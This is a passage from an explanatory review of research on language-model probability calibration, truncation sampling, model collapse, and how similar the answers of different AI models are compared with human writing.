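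LeBrun and colleagues show the errors in graphs, but the perplexities they report give a rough idea of how large the errors are. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that always divides its probability equally among 25 tokens, including the correct one, has a perplexity of 25.

| Learner | Perplexity after 1 million sequences | After 30 million sequences |
|---|---|---|
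| LSTM | 36.5 | 35.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 26.7 | – |
| GPT-2 medium | 25.4 | 21.6 |
| GPT-2 large | – | 21.3 |

The additional data lowered the medium GPT-2's loss by about 0.16 per token, or about 3.3 over a 20-token sentence. The model trained on a million sequences must therefore have underestimated the probability of a typical sentence of that length by a factor of at least about 26. With more data, the errors fell at first and then levelled off, but they remained largest for rare sequences.

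Lack of capacity does not explain the shortfall, because the medium GPT-2 could store the right probabilities for sequences it trained on. After about five passes through the same million sequences, its probabilities for them were almost exactly right, for rare and common sequences alike. This accuracy did not generalize to unseen sequences of the language, whose probabilities stayed too low.

### Where the missing probability went

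If a model gives real sentences too little probability, it must give something else too much. The most common sequences did not receive the excess, so LeBrun and colleagues looked for it in damaged sequences. They made 30 successive random edits to each test sequence, each time swapping two tokens or deleting, inserting or replacing one. They then scored the resulting 15 million strings with the medium GPT-2 trained on 30 million sequences.

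The model underestimated the probability of intact sequences, was about right on slightly damaged ones, and overestimated heavily damaged ones. Rarity alone can't explain this, because even among equally rare strings, the model gave too little probability to well-formed sentences and too much to jumbled ones. It also overestimated strings of randomly chosen tokens. Overall, these models spread probability too widely, and the excess went to malformed strings.

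### What later work confirms and revises

The experiment dates from the GPT-2 era, and 30 million sentences is very little by current standards. Later studies have found the same kind of leakage in newer base models, but their estimates of how quickly it shrinks with scale differ. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), models with 3.5 million parameters trained on an artificial arithmetic corpus put 36 percent of their probability on strings that never occurred. Models with 86 million parameters put only 0.3 percent on such strings, so a large enough network can evidently learn a simple language with almost no leakage.

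In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) studied ordinary text. They compared the entropy of text generated by base models with up to 72 billion parameters with each model's average loss on human text. The two should be equal, but the entropy was higher, and the gap widened as the generated text grew longer because each odd token became part of the context for the next one. On Wikipedia articles and stories, larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. The gap shrank roughly in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.05, and even with an exponent of −0.10, a tenfold reduction would need a ten-billionfold increase in model size.

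Cao and colleagues explain this slow progress with a simple model, in which generation goes wrong whenever the language model draws a token that it saw only once in training. If the token of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the total probability of such tokens falls as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. In ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely helps. In computer code, α was about 1.5, which predicts an exponent of −0.33, close to the measured value of about −0.3. The plateau that LeBrun and colleagues saw may therefore be typical of text, though Cao and colleagues found somewhat faster improvement in the newer model families, with exponents around −0.13.

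Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) found in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that leakage is worst where many continuations are possible. They used a collection of simple stories to build an artificial language in which each word depends only on the previous two, then trained a small network on 100 million tokens of it. Among contexts that were equally frequent in training, those with more possible next words had larger errors, and the errors consistently involved probability leaking to words that never follow. This is partly because storing k alternatives takes roughly k times as much capacity as storing one, and partly because each training example reveals only one of the alternatives. When they trained on the full set of true probabilities instead, which isn't possible with human text, predictions improved mainly in the ambiguous contexts.

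LeBrun and colleagues had reported an apparently opposite result, that learners did better on languages with higher entropy. They tested four versions of their language, with temperatures from 0.70 to 1.15. The two results can probably both be true, because LeBrun and colleagues compared sequences with the same total probability. Such sequences are shorter in a high-entropy language, so the learners had fewer steps at which to go wrong. At a temperature of 1.15, the language was also close to gibberish, so giving probability to gibberish was less of an error.

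The training algorithm may also contribute. The usual algorithm, Adam, divides each adjustment by a running average of the size of recent adjustments. A rare token's probability gets one large upward push when the token appears and many small downward pushes between appearances. The upward push raises the running average, so Adam shrinks that push more than the downward ones. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that, for a close relative of Adam, the token's probability settles below its true frequency. The ratio of learned to true frequency is κ/(2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), where κ is the gap between appearances divided by the memory length of the running average. This ratio is 0.77 for κ = 1 and 0.03 for κ = 10.

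With 4,096 tokens per training step and a common setting of the algorithm, κ exceeds 1 for tokens rarer than about one in 80,000. Kar's formula assumes that tokens appear at regular intervals, and the bias was larger when rare tokens appeared at random. But with 4 million tokens per step, which is more typical of large models, the threshold falls to about one in 80 million, so this bias probably explains little of the leakage in current base models.

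### Cutting off the tail

Before neural networks, language models typically counted how often each word followed the previous few. To avoid an infinite loss, they also gave a little probability to every unseen word, which is called smoothing. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, show that text sampled from a smoothed model can turn into nonsense. Once the program draws an unseen word, the new context is also unseen, so the program has only the artificial probabilities to draw the next word from. Hewitt and colleagues regard the tail of a neural model's distribution as a similar kind of smoothing, which truncation undoes.

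Truncation rules differ in which tokens they keep. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, whereas the number that top-p sampling keeps varies with the context. Holtzman and colleagues preferred top-p because no single k suits every context. A small k discards good words when many are plausible, and a large k admits bad words when few are plausible. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 0.5, the cutoff is 0.05.

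Every such sampling rule uses the model's probabilities to separate good words from bad. Finlayson and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold can exclude all tokens with a true probability of zero, but that it necessarily excludes some possible tokens too. The models in LeBrun and colleagues' experiments underestimated the probability of rare good sentences and overestimated that of bad ones, which makes the two harder to separate by probability.

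The loss of good words adds up quickly over a sentence. Suppose one human word in ten falls outside the kept set. If these exclusions are independent, the probability that all the words in a 20-word sentence are in the set is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. The program can't produce the other 88 percent of such sentences, because each has at least one word that is excluded at that point.

Actual exclusion rates are about this size. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran 5,261 human texts from fiction, Wikipedia and news through five open models and counted the tokens that each rule would have excluded. The last column of the table applies the same arithmetic to the paper's averages.

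| Rule | Human tokens removed | Chance that a 20-token sentence survives |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% | 2% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% | 18% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.0% | 19% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.9% | 45% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, since unusual words tend to cluster. If half of all sentences lost one token in five and the rest lost none, the average would still be one in ten, but about 51 percent of sentences would survive. In a separate test on three GPT-2 models, top-k sampling with k = 10 excluded 42 percent of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, which carry most of a writer's meaning, and 12 percent of those in function words, such as "the" and "of".

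Sampling rules removed a share of human tokens close to the share of the model's probability they removed. In one analysis, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 removed 8.8 percent of human tokens and about 8 percent of the model's probability. The models thus gave unlikely tokens roughly the right total probability, but this doesn't mean that the probability went to the right cases.

Cutoffs that keep similar numbers of candidate tokens can exclude different shares of the tokens in human text. A rule that keeps every token above a fixed probability of 0.0003 excluded 4.2 percent of human tokens while keeping an average of 91 candidates. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 kept an average of 86 candidates but excluded 8.8 percent. The fixed threshold helps because it allows more words where many are plausible. Garcés Arias and colleagues did not have people judge the text this rule produces, so it may also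 allow more bad words.

Lowering the temperature involves a similar trade-off. Cao and colleagues found that it corrected the entropy of base models but raised their loss on human text, which means that they covered human writing less well. Instruction tuning also reduced entropy and raised loss, and it left the entropy of the largest models too low. Cao and colleagues prove that one can, in principle, correct the entropy without raising the loss by adjusting the probability of each candidate token according to how unpredictable the text after it would be. The proof assumes an accurate predictor of that future entropy, and the procedure is too slow to use.

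### Valid and invalid words in the same tail

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested on 14 models whether a better cutoff could keep the good words and drop the bad ones, and concluded that the main obstacle is the models' probabilities. It defines validity as the total probability of all valid responses to a prompt, and diversity as the effective number of alternatives among those responses, divided by how many valid responses exist. Asked to name a US state, a model that named all 50 equally often would score 1 on both measures, while one that always named Texas would score 1 on validity and 0.02 on diversity.

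High scores on both depend on two properties of the next-token probabilities. A model has order calibration if no invalid token is more probable than a valid one. Without it, no probability cutoff can separate the valid tokens from the invalid ones. A model has shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid responses it can lead to. A model with good order calibration but poor shape calibration ranks the valid tokens first but puts most of the probability on a few of them.

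To test the ranking of tokens, Banayeeanzade and colleagues added each candidate token to an unfinished response, let the model complete it, and had a language model grade the result. For a story that began with "In", the top-ranked token of Qwen3.5-35B led to a story set in 2045, which scored 10 out of 10. The token at rank 208 produced the misspelling "Ineeded" and a score of 7. The token at rank 507 produced "Inebriated" and a score of 10, so any cutoff that keeps "Inebriated" also keeps "Ineeded". The token at rank 508 put a Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence, and the result scored 5. A token at rank 10,002 still led to a story that scored 10.

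They summarize this trade-off using precision (the share of kept tokens that are valid) and recall (the share of valid continuations that remain reachable). The best achievable trade-off got worse over the three successive tokens they examined. It improved slightly with model size in the Qwen-3, Llama-3 and Olmo-3 families, but with precision held at 0.8, recall stayed low and did not rise steadily with size. Losses of recall multiply from one token to the next, as in the 20-word sentence.

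To see how much this reduces variety, they sampled the first two tokens only from tokens graded valid, then let the model continue normally. They measured diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the responses. For the other methods, they reported the best result among the settings that kept validity at 0.8 or above.

| Method | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|
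| Only tokens graded valid | 0.40 |
| Top-k | 0.33 |
| Min-p | 0.29 |
| Top-p | 0.25 |
| No cutoff | 0.25 |

These averages have a spread of 0.11 to 0.15, so the smaller differences may not mean much. Still, controlling just two tokens increased diversity more than any of the standard rules did, and top-p sampling did no better than temperature alone.

Tasks with a known set of valid answers can separate errors in how a model spreads probability from errors in how it ranks tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to name a random US state. At each step, they kept as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid tokens, without checking which ones were valid. Validity and diversity both reached 1, so the model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones. The usual lack of variety came from concentrated probabilities and from cutoffs that missed the boundary between valid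 and invalid tokens. When models had to produce random digits with a constraint on their sum, the same rule did not reach these scores, so the ranking was wrong as well.

A higher temperature can't fully correct a badly shaped probability distribution, even when the model ranks every valid token above every invalid one. Suppose each token is one tenth as probable as the one ranked above it, and only the first two are valid. Invalid tokens then have a total probability of 0.01, and the rest is split between the two valid tokens in the proportions 0.91 and 0.09. The effective number of alternatives is 1.36 out of a possible 2. Over ten such steps it is about 21, although 1,024 sequences are valid. Raising the temperature would even out the two valid tokens, but it would also make invalid tokens more probable at every step. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that when probabilities decline steadily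 in this way, diversity must shrink exponentially with the number of steps that offer a choice.

The study's standard of diversity differs from human variability because it treats all valid responses as equally desirable. People don't use valid alternatives equally often, so a model that matched people perfectly would usually score below 1. The grading of stories also allows odd beginnings. A capable model can write a good story after almost any word, and one of the alternatives counted as lost, at rank 35,007, opens in Darth Vader's castle, where few people would begin. The grader also disagreed with human annotators on about a fifth of the texts. The study is strong evidence that sampling rules exclude much acceptable text, but it doesn't measure how much of that text people would write. It also shows that one distribution can contain both errors, with too much probability on a few words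 and a long tail that mixes good and bad ones.

### Repeated training on model output

The tail can disappear entirely if each new model learns from the output of the last. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) reviews the work that followed. Chance alone can start the process. An expression with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and a model that never sees it is unlikely to produce it. Truncated sampling speeds this up by removing rare words in every generation. According to research cited in *SynthSentry* (2026), the loss cuts off the far end of the tail rather than thinning the whole tail evenly. Whether collapse occurs depends on how good the first model is and how much human text remains in the training data. The danger is greatest when model output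 replaces the earlier data. Studies cited in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) found that adding fresh human data, or keeping all earlier data alongside the new output, can prevent complete collapse. Researchers disagree about the second remedy, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that keeping the earlier data only delays the loss.

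## Many models given the same open-ended questions

Nobody knows how often people would give each possible answer to a request such as "Write a metaphor involving time", so researchers can't compare a model with exact probabilities, as LeBrun and colleagues did with their artificial language. Instead, they collect many answers to each request and measure how similar the answers are. The best-known study concluded in 2025 that assistants from different companies give strikingly similar answers. A re-examination in 2026 accepted that the answers are concentrated but rejected much of the argument the first study based on that finding. Neither study had usable human answers, but a third study supplied them later in 2026.

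### The Artificial Hivemind study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took their requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. They kept English requests of 15 to 200 characters and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help sort them, which left about 26,000 that allow many reasonable answers. From these they chose a representative set of 100, including "Name one meaning of life" and "Generate a joke about electric vehicles".

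The researchers put each request 50 times to more than 70 models, at a temperature of 1 and with top-p sampling at p = 0.9. Top-p sampling itself removes some variety. They measured the similarity of the answers with an embedding model from OpenAI. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

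They also measured how hard it is to tell the models apart. For each request, they pooled the 1,250 answers of 25 models and picked out the 50 that most resembled one another. If each model had its own distinctive way of answering, all 50 would come from a single model. The 50 answers came from about eight models on average, and for some requests from more than ten.

The paper's main example was the metaphor about time. The answers of the 25 models formed "just two primary clusters" on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, a larger one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

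Jiang and colleagues then tested whether min-p sampling, which its inventors had presented as a way to increase variety, would make the answers more varied. With min-p and a temperature of 2, 81 percent of the pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61 percent were above 0.8. The researchers concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level", so that users would not have to intervene. They acknowledged that their study doesn't identify the cause of the similarity, and that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify the answers.

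### One dominant metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the time metaphors using two sets of answers. They asked 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for metaphors about time and eleven other topics, 50 times per topic. They also obtained the answers that 43 open-weight models had given in the original study. Claude Fable 5, which was not among the models tested, read every answer about time and recorded what each one compared time to. As a check, a second run labeled 100 answers from each set without seeing the first run's labels. The main comparison the second run identified was among those the first run had recorded for all 100 answers from the newer models and for 96 of the 100 from the original study.

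| Time compared to | 15 mostly newer models, all 750 answers | The 617 of these with a single metaphor | 43 models from the original study, 2,150 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

Some answers offer several metaphors and count once for each, so the first column adds up to more than 100 percent. The river is by far the most common metaphor in every column, followed by many rarer ones. The weaver never ranks second, so there is no second cluster of the kind Jiang and colleagues described.

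The two-dimensional map made the answers look simpler than they were because it captured only 18 to 19 percent of the variation in the original data. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran three clustering methods on fuller versions of the embeddings and found between 4 and 44 clusters in the original answers. These counts are weaker evidence than the labels because they depend heavily on the method, and some coarse settings return exactly two clusters.

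The corrected description makes the models look less varied than the original. Among answers with a single metaphor, the effective number of alternatives is 1.86, slightly below the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give. Many of the less common metaphors come from five models that often answer the request for a metaphor with a list of several. Of the 37 comparisons the newer models made, 26 appeared only in such lists.

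Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a better prompt might bring out more than two metaphors, because many others already appear in response to the ordinary request. If models knew only two, they say, only a change to the models could add a third. The lists show that at least five of the models have other metaphors available. The evidence is thinner for the remaining ten, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether each model has its own range of less common metaphors.

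Time was also one of the topics with the most concentrated answers. In samples of 100 answers per topic, the most common idea accounted for roughly 68 percent of answers about time and 72 percent of those about change, but only 23 or 24 percent for hope, silence, food and nature. The river example therefore makes these models look more repetitive than they are on most topics, though even a quarter of answers sharing one idea could be more than people would produce.

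### What a similarity above 0.8 means

Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for pairs of answers to unrelated requests. A score of 0.8 is high by this standard, since only about one unrelated pair in 2,000 reaches it. But any two answers to the same request are more similar because they share a topic and format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore used a stricter comparison, with answers to the same request that express different ideas. They identified different ideas by clustering the embeddings for 50 requests and by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas for 15.

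| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, with min-p sampling | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, separated by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, separated by labels | 54% | 20% |

Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas pass the 0.8 threshold, so passing it doesn't show that two answers repeat an idea. But the pairs in the original study pass it two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the effect is real, though smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests had suggested.

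The size of the remaining effect is uncertain. The original study's figures describe pairs from the same model, while most of the pairs with different ideas come from different models, so a model's own phrasing could explain part of the gap. The gap could also be understated, because all the answers come from assistants, and if assistants share a style, it raises the similarity of answers with different ideas too. Style has almost no effect across unrelated requests, where the median similarity is 0.111 for pairs from one model and 0.109 for pairs from two models, but it may matter more when the topic is the same.

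Cosine similarity is a mediocre guide to whether two answers share an idea. A pair that shares an idea has a higher similarity than a pair that doesn't about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* describes two explanations of a linear graph, from the same set of requests, that had a similarity of 0.852 under another embedding model even though they gave incompatible definitions. Three people rated the pair on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings averaged 3 for similarity of meaning, 1 for form and 2 overall.

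Some of the 100 requests also leave little room for variety. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026), which reuses the set, rates several of them as low in openness, including requests for a short summary about the Nissan R390 racing car and a 30-word essay on global warming. People would presumably give similar answers to these as well.

The finding that about eight models contribute to the 50 most similar answers is hard to interpret for the same reason. If a model's identity made no difference, the 50 answers would be like a random draw, which would miss each model with a probability of about 0.125 and so include about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is between 22 and the single model expected if every model had its own way of answering. Nobody knows what the number would be for 25 people who each wrote 50 answers.

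### Whether the remedy has to come from training

The case for changing how models are trained rested on the failure of min-p sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling rule is weak evidence about other remedies, and that Jiang and colleagues never tested a change in training. They also doubt that min-p sampling increases variety. Some of the same researchers had earlier reanalyzed the human ratings collected by the inventors of min-p, and found no advantage over ordinary sampling in variety or quality. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did find an advantage for min-p, but it was small relative to the variation in their results.

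Schaeffer and colleagues then tried a remedy that the original study had left out, rewording the request for a metaphor in five ways. They gave each version to the same 15 models on the same 12 topics. One version asked for an original metaphor without clichés, and another asked the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. The most effective version began "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés."

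With the poet prompt, the average similarity among all the models' answers fell from about 0.66 to 0.56. These answers were about a quarter shorter than those to the ordinary request, so longer answers don't explain the drop. Among answers that the labeler could assign to a recurring idea, the share expressing the most common one also fell, from 48 to 34 percent.

It is less clear whether the models had more ideas. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The share of answers that fitted no recurring idea rose from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent under the two rewordings that Schaeffer and colleagues examined this way. Those answers may contain many rare ideas or just odd wording, and the labels don't show which. Nobody assessed the quality of the metaphors.

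The rewordings also increased the variation within each model's own answers more than the differences between models. Under the poet prompt, the angular spread of the models' average answers increased for only one of the 12 topics, although those averages differed in more directions than before. So when 15 models are all told to be startling, they may still do it in similar ways.

The experiment refutes the claim that only retraining can change the measured variety. It also weakens the argument about sparing users the effort of writing such an instruction, because a company can add one to its product without the user seeing it. Whether any prompt brings the variety up to a human level is a separate question, and answering it requires a known human distribution for comparison.

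One result from Jiang and colleagues does point towards training. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers, and found that people often disagreed about which answer was better. They also compared the ratings with the scores of reward models, the programs that grade answers during reinforcement learning. The scores matched people's average ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. If a reward model consistently gives one of several equally popular answers a higher score, training will make that answer more common even though people don't like it more than the others.

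This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. A correlation usually falls when one keeps only the cases with similar values, even if the grader is as accurate as before, just as height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than among everyone else. Jiang and colleagues also tested no base models, so they could not tell how much of the similarity came from pretraining. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) has since tested models at successive training stages on the same 100 requests.

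### Human answers in 13 languages

According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett had already found in 2026 that models' answers to psychological tests of creativity are much more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in how the answers are structured. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) provided human answers to ordinary chatbot requests.

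The 390 open-ended prompts, 30 in each of 13 languages, came from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote to help train assistants. At least three people had replied to each prompt. Twenty-three open-weight models, all with assistant training, each answered every prompt 50 times. The temperature, cutoff and embedding model were the same as in the original study. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.657 for answers from two different people.

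Both gaps are much larger than their margins of error. The gap between one model and different people was 0.200 (95 percent interval 0.186 to 0.214), and the gap between different models and different people was 0.093 (0.078 to 0.108). Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers more alike than people's. The eight exceptions all involved one of two tiny models, with 270 million and 600 million parameters, whose text in languages other than English often broke down. Their answers varied too much, so their low similarity doesn't mean that they vary as people do.

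An embedding model trained mostly on English might place all Japanese or Polish texts close together. Davey and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison between one model and different people with two other embedding models and with a measure that uses no embedding. This measure divides the number of distinct four-character sequences that two texts share by the number that occur in either. "River" contains "rive" and "iver", and "rivers" adds "vers", so these two words score two thirds.

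| Measure | Two answers from one model | Answers from two people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI embedding | 0.857 | 0.657 |
| BGE-M3 embedding | 0.870 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3 embedding | 0.866 | 0.666 |
| Four-character sequences | 0.275 | 0.133 |
| Four-character sequences, first 500 characters | 0.268 | 0.130 |

The gap appears on every measure, so it isn't specific to one embedding model. The character sequences mainly capture wording, though, so a model that used the same phrases to express different ideas would still score high for similarity.

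The last row of the table deals with length. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and people's 585, and longer texts can share more sequences because they contain more. Cutting every text to its first 500 characters hardly changed the result, and a similar test with one of the embedding models also showed little change. Davey and colleagues point out that the cut is a crude control. It shortened 80 percent of the models' answers but only 38 percent of people's, so it often compares the opening of a long answer with a complete short one. Five of the Qwen models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, and that text remained in the comparison. If the reasoning tends to open with stock phrases, it would make those models look more repetitive. That can't explain the whole gap, because all 23 models in the main analysis showed it.

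None of these checks covers the comparison between different models and different people, which Davey and colleagues report with only the OpenAI embedding and no length control. That gap is also the smaller of the two, so a difference in length or style could more easily explain it. For example, people put varying amounts of effort into their replies, while assistants almost always write at length and in a similar register. Part of the 0.093 may therefore reflect a common assistant style.

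### The Basque exception

Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. It also had the smallest gap between one model and different people on every measure. With the OpenAI embedding, that gap was 0.076, compared with 0.270 in Russian. With the four-character sequences, it was almost zero (0.001).

The most likely reason is that the models write Basque badly. Davey and colleagues had 21 of the models translate about a thousand sentences from English into each of the other languages and scored the results. Models that translated better into a language also showed a larger gap in it, with each standard deviation of improvement in the translation score associated with an increase of about 0.036 in the gap. The amount of Wikipedia text in a language and the complexity of its word forms did not reliably predict the gap.

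Errors can make a weak model's answers look varied even if they don't contain more ideas. Errors can't fully explain the relationship, though, because it held when Davey and colleagues left out the cases in which a model often failed to answer in the right language. They do not claim that better command of a language causes the loss of variety. Models that are better at a language may also have had more assistant training in it. Volunteers wrote the prompts separately in each language, so some of the differences between languages may come from the topics.

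### What three people per prompt can show

With about three people per prompt, there are only about three pairs of human answers to compare. This makes the similarity figure for any single prompt very noisy, but it doesn't bias the average across prompts. The expected similarity between two randomly chosen people's answers is the same whether the sample has three people or fifty, and most of the noise cancels out over 390 prompts.

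However, average similarity gives little information about how human answers are distributed. If all three people compare time to a river, the true share who would do so might be 95 percent or 60 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues propose the share of the most common metaphor as the natural statistic for comparing models with people, but three answers are far too few to estimate it. They also suspected writers in their own pilot of using language models. If some of the OpenAssistant volunteers did the same, the volunteers' answers would probably be more alike than genuine ones, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

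The multilingual study provides the missing comparison between the models' similarity scores and people's. It also makes it less likely that the findings depend on one embedding model. But similar embeddings needn't mean similar ideas, and nobody labeled the ideas in the human and model answers. Because the prompts were different, the study also can't show whether 80 or 90 percent of people would also choose the river. It didn't include the proprietary assistants that most people use.

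### Sampling one model twice and comparing two models

Davey and colleagues' three averages answer different questions, and which comparison is fair depends on the question.

| Comparison | Average similarity | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One model, two answers | 0.857 | How alike are the answers that two users of the same assistant receive? |
| Two models, one answer each | 0.750 | How alike are the answers of users who choose different assistants? |
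| Two people, one answer each | 0.657 | How alike would the answers be if the users asked different people? |
| One person, two answers | not measured | How much does an individual repeat themselves? |

Davey and colleagues justify comparing one model with many people by arguing that most people hear from many different humans but consult the same model. To judge the effect on a society where one assistant is dominant, 0.857 and 0.657 are the right figures to compare. They don't measure whether a model repeats itself more than an individual does, since one person asked the same thing 50 times would be repetitive too. Testing that would require asking the same people again, and they would remember their first answers.

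Comparing different models with different people is the closer match, because each answer then has a separate author on both sides. It tests whether models as a group are as varied as people. Suppose users divide themselves evenly among M assistants. Two random users then have the same assistant with probability 1/M, so the expected similarity of their answers is

0.857/M + 0.750 × (1 − 1/M)

This value is 0.857 with one assistant, 0.804 with two and 0.771 with five, and it never falls below 0.750, however many there are. A market with many assistants of this kind would close a little over half of the gap to people. Qiu and colleagues got a worse result by pooling lists of words, as the mixture contained fewer different words than the most varied model produced alone.

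The average distance between two models' answers, where distance is one minus similarity, is 0.250. Of this, 0.143 comes from the spread of each model's answers around its own average. The remaining 0.107, which is the difference between 0.857 and 0.750, comes from how far apart the two models' averages lie.

Schaeffer and colleagues use an example from ecology to show why variation within models should be separated from variation between them. In one forest, every plot contains all 50 species. In another, each plot contains a single species, but the plots differ. Both forests have the same species overall, but in the second all the variety is between plots. Similarly, using several models adds variety if each model repeats itself but differs from the others, but not if they all vary within the same narrow range. In the metaphors Schaeffer and colleagues studied, variation within models made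 up about 56 percent of the total and differences between models about 44 percent. These models are therefore not interchangeable, even though the river is the most common metaphor for most of them.

### Three years of releases

Models might become more distinctive as they improve, or more alike as companies train them on similar data. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend in 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the 100 requests from the Artificial Hivemind study and the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that involves naming unconventional uses for everyday objects, such as a shoe or a hammer. Each model answered each prompt once, at a temperature of 1 and without a top-p cutoff.

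Patel and colleagues divided the release months into nine successive periods and compared only models from different providers within the same period. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance between two models' answers fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Some providers have released many more models than others, so they recalculated the trend 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period. The distance fell every time on both sets of prompts.

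The trend is therefore consistent in direction, but very small for everyday requests. This fits with Schaeffer and colleagues' measurements of repetition within single models. Their models were mostly newer, but answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, much like the figures in the original study, so the newer models had not become noticeably less repetitive.

The larger fall on the Alternate Uses Task is harder to interpret. It was measured on ten objects, and Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text. If newer models give the same number of uses, with the same headings and similar amounts of explanation, their lists would become more alike even if the uses did not. Patel and colleagues did not control for length or format, and they list both among the checks still to be made. The early periods also contain few models, so each one has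 a large influence on the slope.

With only one answer per prompt from each model, the study also can't show why the distance between models' answers fell. The models' average answers could have moved closer together, or each model could have become more repetitive while the averages stayed the same. Repeated samples from each model would distinguish these explanations. The study has no human answers of its own, so it can't show whether the early models were already more alike than people, or whether some of them differed mainly because they made more mistakes.

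## Grammar, vocabulary and style in longer texts

Embedding similarity mixes the ideas of two texts with their wording, so it can't show whether a model repeats ideas or wording. Linguists avoid this problem by measuring features of the writing, such as sentence length, grammatical constructions or the number of different words. Some compare a human text with a new one that a model wrote from the same starting point, and others compare human texts with a model's rewrites of them.

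Models can differ from people in how often they use a linguistic feature on average, or in how much that use varies from text to text. Suppose people use between 0 and 20 contractions, such as "don't", per thousand words, and 8 on average. A model that used 8 in every text would match the average but not the variation, and one that used 20 in every text would match neither. Many published comparisons report only averages, which are little help in judging whether models vary as people do.

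### Grammatical habits of base models and assistants

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, which included academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, scripts and transcribed speech. They gave the first passage to six models, asked each to write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the second passage. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. All six models gave a usable answer for 8,290 of the texts.

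The researchers counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to describe different kinds of speech and writing. One is the present participial clause. GPT-4o's sentence "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows" contains two, which begin with "leaning" and "evading". GPT-4o used such clauses 5.3 times as often as people did. It used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often. It used the passive voice without a named agent about half as often.

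The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 also overused participial clauses and nominalizations, while the base versions were much closer to human rates. The two versions share their pretraining, so the difference probably comes from post-training. These patterns were much the same in the models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of its texts. Such words are unremarkable in fiction, but GPT-4o also used them in genres where people avoid them, so in this respect it varied less between genres than people do. The base models' most extreme overuse of words had a different cause. The smaller base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times.

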